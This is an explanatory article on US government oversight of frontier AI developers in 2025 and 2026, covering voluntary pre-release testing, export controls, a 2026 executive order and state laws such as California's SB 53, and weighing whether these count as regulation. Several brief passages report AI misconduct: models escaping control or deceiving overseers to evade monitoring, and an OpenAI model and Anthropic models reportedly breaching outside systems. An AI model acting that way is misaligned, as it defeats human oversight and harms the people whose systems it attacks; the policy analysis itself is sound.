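# Government intervention in frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026, and whether it is meaningful safety regulation

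## The companies, the agencies and the sequence of events

In 2025 and 2026 the US executive branch intervened repeatedly in the work of the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Officials tested models before public release, applied export-control law to a model already on the market, declared one developer a security risk and collected signed pledges from six companies. Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law during this period. The administration does not present its measures as regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, says, however, that although the central order, issued in June 2026, stops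 short of compulsory approval, it seems meant to get a similar result through voluntary participation.

### Frontier models and the companies that make them

GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* defines a frontier model as the most advanced general-purpose AI model at a given moment. A model at the frontier one year may therefore be ordinary the next. The main frontier developers, the companies that train such models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The events also involve Microsoft, which has agreed to government testing, and the chip designer Nvidia, which signed the same pledges as the developers.

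American officials first wrote a legal definition of frontier AI in 2023, in an executive order by President Joe Biden. They used the term "dual-use foundation model", which the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* is more commonly called "frontier AI". The order (Federal Register, 2023) lists three dangers that such a model might pose. It might substantially help non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It might also escape human control by deceiving the people who oversee it, which, unlike the other two dangers, does not require a person with bad intentions.

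Developers add safeguards to their public models, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. The Biden administration's definition of a dual-use model included models with safeguards, so it depended on what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

### The federal bodies and their powers

No federal agency is responsible for licensing AI models. The government's existing powers over AI are spread across the Commerce Department, the White House, the Pentagon and a few other bodies, and most of them predate concerns about AI.

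The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, and in autumn 2026 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. CAISI examines models under agreements with their developers, but it cannot demand a model or delay a release. By its own count, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

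CAISI does this work on very little money. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, put its operating budget at $15 million, compared with the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it needs to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration dismissed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, a few days after he took the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally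 to a White House office.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of Commerce, has much stronger powers. It runs export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with foreigners. BIS can impose that requirement on a single company immediately by sending an "is-informed letter", without writing a general rule. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center called the episode chaotic in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic suspended the model for everyone a day after the ban, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

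Two White House offices matter mainly because they coordinate the other agencies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises him on science and technology. Neither can license or forbid a model, but their reach grew during 2026. In October, Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI, and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

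The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a formal role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and signals-intelligence agency. The NSA's director uses a classified threshold to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The decision places no duty on the developer, because the order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. Treasury designs the voluntary scheme with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI companies.

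The Pentagon has leverage because it is a very large customer. It can decline to buy from a company, or go further and designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars or limits the company's products in government work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the Claude models without restrictions, and Anthropic then went to court.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It deals with the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the force and the signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the pledges, though the pledges remain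 voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### The reporting duty that Trump repealed

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government already had one compulsory measure aimed at frontier developers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry and gather information from it for national defence.

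The companies had to report training runs under way or planned, who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done about those flaws.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on computing thresholds. It applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold for models in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

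Biden's order mainly required companies to inform the government. It set no standard that a model had to meet, and nothing in its reporting section stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report results only from tests they had already run. Some later accounts make the order sound stricter. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* includes a description of it as an instruction to test models and share the results before release, which goes further than the order's text.

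In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reporting duty a regular requirement, using the bureau's long-standing power to survey the defence industry (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). It had already run a pilot survey. Many Republicans and people in the industry regarded the use of the Defense Production Act as overreach. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

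The rest of 2025 followed from that choice. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) describes a year of deregulation and attempts to override state law with federal law, known as pre-emption. On 23 July the administration published its AI Action Plan, a programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Three executive orders came with it. They told agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, called for faster approval of data centres, and set up a new programme to promote American AI exports (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). Kratsios later summarised the plan's priorities for a House committee as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology (Wilson Center, *America’s AI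 Action Plan After One Year*). Safety testing was not among them, although the plan did leave CAISI with work to do.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework in the same spirit. The framework asked that agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, but its general aim was to leave American companies largely free to outpace China.

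### Claude Mythos Preview

Eighteen days after that framework, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the model might be used for cyberattacks unless software makers could first test their own defences with it, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). No law required Anthropic to withhold the model. Within three days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while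 the Pentagon was still fighting his company in court, as Axios reported in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). As well as being concerned about the threat, the administration wanted wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said on television that future models should be released to the public only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

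The administration did not go that far. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May (AI Law Wiki, 2026), but officials then quarrelled over the executive order. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The White House called off a signing planned for 21 May out of concern for American competitiveness, and the final text cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The speed of the change is hard to explain without Mythos, but Mythos may not explain all of it. GZERO Media also pointed to voters who were souring on AI and blaming data centres for their energy bills, and in April few people outside Anthropic had seen the model. Even CISA had no access to it.

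### Main interventions, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order, and with it the reporting duty | White House |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the order on removing barriers to American AI leadership | Platformer |
| 23 July 2025 | The administration publishes the AI Action Plan with three executive orders | Akin Gump |
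| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Taft |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | GZERO Media |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes its legislative framework for AI | GZERO Media |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 17 April 2026 | Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei | Axios |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | AI Law Wiki |
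| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary pre-release testing | White House |
| Week of 8 June 2026 | The government bans foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 | Brennan Center |
| 26 June 2026 | Anthropic says the government will allow Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | Chatham House |
| 1 July 2026 | Fable 5 is available to the public again worldwide | Chatham House |
| July 2026 | OpenAI announces a wide release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the government | Axios |
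| 29 September 2026 | The White House unveils a "super intelligence" order and the Accord | Robles |
| 12 October 2026 | News emerges of a plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House | Reuters |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes deadlines for the Accord's six signatories | Stan |

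## What makes a government measure safety regulation

How much of the federal intervention of 2025 and 2026 counts as regulation depends partly on the definition, and scholars define the word in very different ways. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the legal scholar Julia Black called this "definitional chaos".

### Selznick's definition and Black's

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave one of the most widely used definitions of regulation in 1985: "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency" over activities that the community values (quoted in Koop and Lodge, *What is regulation?*, 2015). The control must be systematic and lasting, so an isolated intervention does not count. The reference to valued activities excludes most of criminal law, which prohibits acts such as burglary instead of setting conditions for them.

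Black's own, wider definition of regulation is a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The attempt must follow some defined standard or purpose and be intended to produce a result, at least in broad terms. It may include ways of setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. The definition does not require a public agency, so an industry association or an auditor can regulate. It does not require control either, because Black still counts a failed attempt as regulation, though ineffective. She kept the requirement of intention because otherwise markets, culture and technology would all "regulate", and the word would cover most of social science.

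Whether some of the main American measures count as regulation depends on which of these definitions is used. CAISI is a public agency, but it tests only what developers agree to show it, which is hard to describe as control in Selznick's sense. The testing may well be regulation in Black's sense if it continues and serves a defined purpose. The same is true of the voluntary pledges in the White House Accord.

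The June 2026 ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, by contrast, fits neither definition well, because it was a single order withdrawn within weeks. But it would count as regulation under another definition Black quotes, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers any legal instrument, including orders and licences, by which a government imposes obligations or constraints on the private sector. People who agree on the facts could therefore still disagree about whether Washington regulated frontier AI in 2026, depending on which definition they use.

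To find out what scholars usually mean by regulation, Koop and Lodge coded 101 of the most-cited articles on it in six social sciences. Only 14 percent explicitly defined the term, but all treated regulation as intentional, 98 percent associated it with binding standards, and 96 percent associated it with a public regulator. Ordinary scholarly usage is therefore closer to Selznick's definition, but it does not rule out Black's. Forty-one percent of the articles also included non-binding standards, 35 percent included private regulators, and none explicitly excluded either. The study describes typical regulation but does not settle what else counts.

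### Practices that resemble regulation

Companies regulate themselves when they write and enforce their own rules. By 2025 the major frontier developers had made a voluntary practice of publishing frameworks that describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as California's legislature acknowledged in its frontier AI law, SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Co-regulation divides the work between industry and the state. Under SB 53, for example, each large developer writes its own framework, which the law then makes binding on that developer.

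In procurement, the government sets terms as a customer. Under the July 2025 order on ideologically neutral language models, for example, a developer that disliked the terms could still sell a different model to everyone else. Koop and Lodge cite the economist Roger Noll, who describes a regulator as a referee between other parties, with no budgetary stake in the outcome. A government buying software doesn't fit that description because it is one of the parties. However, some definitions of regulation in Black's survey include procurement, and a large enough customer can change a whole market.

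Industrial policy is meant to make an industry grow. Two examples from July 2025 are the faster approval of data centres and the programme to promote American AI exports. Both benefit companies and require little safety work in return.

A one-off command can restrict a company more tightly than most regulation does. The order on Fable 5 did so, but it set no requirements for other developers. A published government rule that applied the same restriction to every model above a stated level of capability would have looked much more like regulation.

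### The regulation test

The regulation test was developed for this reference from the work of Selznick, Black, and Koop and Lodge. It has seven questions about a measure's form and one about its effect.

1. Does the measure aim at safety? Protecting people from harm must be among its purposes, though it need not be the only one.
2. Is its standard stated in advance, so that a developer can know what it has to do before it acts?
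3. Does it cover all comparable developers?
4. Can it compel a developer that would prefer not to comply?
5. Does someone independent of the developer verify compliance?
6. Does a breach have consequences?
7. Must officials give reasons for their decisions, and can the developer appeal?
8. Does it change what developers do?

The questions on standards, compulsion, verification and consequences come from an idea Black takes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A system controls behaviour only if it can set a standard, gather information about whether behaviour meets it, and modify the behaviour. The question about aims reflects Black's emphasis on intention, and the one about coverage reflects Selznick's contrast between systematic and ad hoc control.

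Asking whether officials must give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals needs a separate defence. Noll associates regulation with administrative law and quasi-judicial procedure, but Black's definition includes neither. Black also warns against calling a practice regulation and then demanding accountability merely because the label suggests it. The reason to include the question is practical, because officials who don't have to explain their decisions can favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

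The eighth question, about effect, determines whether regulation is "meaningful". It is separate from the others because, as Black says, regulation can fail and still be regulation. Equally, a polite request might change a company's behaviour more than a badly enforced statute. Defenders of voluntary schemes could fairly complain that these fail the question about compulsion by design, but such schemes can still pass the question about effect.

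The test has no fixed passing score. Black considers whether regulation might be a "cluster concept", meaning that a practice qualifies if it has enough of a set of features, even without one or two of them. The seven questions on form work roughly this way, and even undisputed regulation may do badly on some of them, as SB 53 does.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the general threshold in Biden's repealed order. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

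SB 53 aims to reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as both a boost to innovation and a protection for the public, but having both aims does not disqualify it as safety regulation.

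A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures its model weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months.

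All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The list of critical incidents is fairly narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Deception is the one type that counts even if nobody has been hurt. A developer must report it if a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

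SB 53 is weaker on standards. It sets out developers' duties in advance but does not specify how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators from shortly before the bill passed, says the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and calls its approach "very light-touch". A developer can weaken its own framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

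Independent verification is weaker still. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to meet objections. The law now requires companies only to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved with each model. It partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures could reveal problems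 that an auditor would miss, but they depend on someone inside the company being willing to speak, and the final version of the bill dropped protection for contractors.

Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier draft. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too have to report incidents. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only by suing. This slows enforcement, but it requires the state to make its case before a judge and lets the developer defend itself.

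SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it gives officials no power to block a release. A company could publish a worrying risk assessment on the same day as the model and still comply with the law, unless the release broke the company's own framework. SB 53 is still regulation under both Selznick's and Black's definitions, because it imposes lasting public duties on a class of companies and courts can enforce them. Its effect on what developers do is harder to judge, because the largest ones were publishing frameworks before the law required it.

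Non-binding federal guidance could become enforceable through a provision of California law. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

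### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to SB 53, and it now uses the same revenue threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The maximums are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

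New York goes further than California by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to register with the state (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. New York is also building a regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules but made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. All three states face the federal order of December 2025 against state AI laws.

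The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more of developers than SB 53 does. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

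## Voluntary testing before release

Unlike the European Commission, CAISI cannot order a developer to withdraw a model, and it gets access to models only because developers agree to provide it. This arrangement began under Biden and continued under Trump. In June 2026 Trump added a second voluntary scheme, led by the NSA.

### The agreements with developers

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart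 to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could have broken its commitment to share models without breaking the law.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and mission on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no binding rules to lift, so the practical change was to its list of tasks.

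Testing under voluntary agreements remained one of CAISI's tasks, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention loss of human control, the third danger in Biden's order. He added work on foreign AI, including a search for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. CAISI also became the industry's main point of contact in government, with instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Defending the companies' interests abroad gives CAISI some reason not to embarrass them when it tests their models. This is a ground for caution, but not evidence that CAISI ever softened a finding.

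In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that week that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five companies. Meta was not in either announcement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described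 the three new agreements and gave no explanation. NIST had also sent the announcement as an email bulletin.

### How the testing works

CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what someone with a good jailbreak could get out of the model.

Specialists from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The 2026 agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, so evaluators can work with secret material. In his 2025 list, Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations. The centre had therefore moved closer to the security agencies even before the June order gave one of them the main role.

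The Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work, says a serious evaluation has three parts. Evaluators first need a suite of tests, and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons they will probably have to build it with departments such as Energy or Homeland Security. They then have to find the scaffolding that gets the best performance from the model. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, and changing it can greatly change the model's score. Finally, they read the model's reasoning, which may run to hundreds of pages, because they can't tell from the score alone whether the model passed by trying every possibility or failed only because a question had a mistake in it.

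A hurried evaluation tends to underestimate a model, because testers who haven't found the right scaffolding see only part of what it can do. A reassuring result is therefore less reliable when CAISI is short of time or staff. Yet the announcements of 2024 and 2026 specify no minimum period of access before release.

CAISI's voluntary tests have no failing grade. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer can either fix the problem or release the model anyway. NIST describes the goal as "driving voluntary product improvements". Officials can also ignore CAISI's findings. In June 2026, the government forced Fable 5 off the market. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

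### The draft that Trump declined to sign

The White House began work on a more formal process after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 19 May 2026 the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on a planned executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the order would allow intelligence and other agencies to review advanced models before release under a voluntary framework.

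Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office two days later, with technology executives present. He cancelled because he did not like what he saw in the text, according to PBS. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Trump gave no other reason in public. The website Tech Jacks Solutions repeats unconfirmed reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied him directly against the draft, and that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a review of only 14 days. The site is not a strong source, and it calls the draft's 90-day review mandatory, which contradicts Reuters and PBS. If the draft was voluntary, as seems likely, Trump turned down a scheme that no developer would have had to join. On the day he signed the final version, PBS could not tell how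 much it differed from the draft. The clearest known change is that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The text the White House published has five sections. Section 1 sets out the purpose and attributes America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Section 2 is about defending computer systems. Its first clauses give military and civilian agencies 30 days to strengthen their own defences. It also requires CISA to make defensive tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks. Those tools may include covered frontier models where appropriate.

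Section 2(d) creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Models like Mythos can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may be scanning the same software at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse could make a model less dangerous by helping to fix the flaws the model might exploit, but it places no conditions on the model.

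Section 3 contains the provisions on models. Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which evaluators can compare models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies consult NIST's director when designing the process, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST's director about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

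The threshold measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order adds nothing to that testing.

A developer also cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, because the benchmarking is secret and officials share the results only "as appropriate". *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this secrecy with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power the run will use, and so whether the Act's presumption of systemic risk will apply.

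Clause (b) calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model under development is covered, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The developer could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

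The 30 days in the order come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public sees it. News reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have had the model for up to 30 days before those organisations did. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the terms of the order. The order does not provide for an extension if testers find something serious on the last day.

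Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore kept its export controls, and within two weeks the government had used them against Fable 5.

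Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under a standard clause in Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

Lawyers nonetheless advised clients to take the voluntary scheme seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and said the framework might become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

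### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. The official said the administration was not obliged to broadcast the document just because it was unclassified.

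The next day officials took invited companies through the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. According to Fortune (2026), the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not let them take away, scan or photograph the final document, and by September the companies were relying largely on memory, sources told Axios.

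Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release.

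That request is reasonable because developers keep training and adjusting a model until late in the process, so test results from an early version may not hold for the final one. But a late test does little to prevent harm that a model causes during development. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the final framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release, and cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence of this gap. Forlini adds that Anthropic later confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models.

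The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it or switch the model off, but it cannot recall an open model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The case for thorough examination before release is therefore strongest for open models with strong cyber capabilities. The administration most likely excluded open models to keep American ones competitive with China's, but officials have not publicly explained the decision.

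By September companies still did not know how to begin a review, who would have access to their models or exactly which models were covered. One source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry on implementation, and it still planned to keep the document private.

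Semafor reported that the secrecy might keep some companies from opting in, because those that had not been briefed knew too little about the scheme. The effect on the largest developers may have been small, because most of them were already submitting models. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. Before the briefing, Semafor had also expected the framework to mirror the evaluations then under way.

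### Money, publication and the White House

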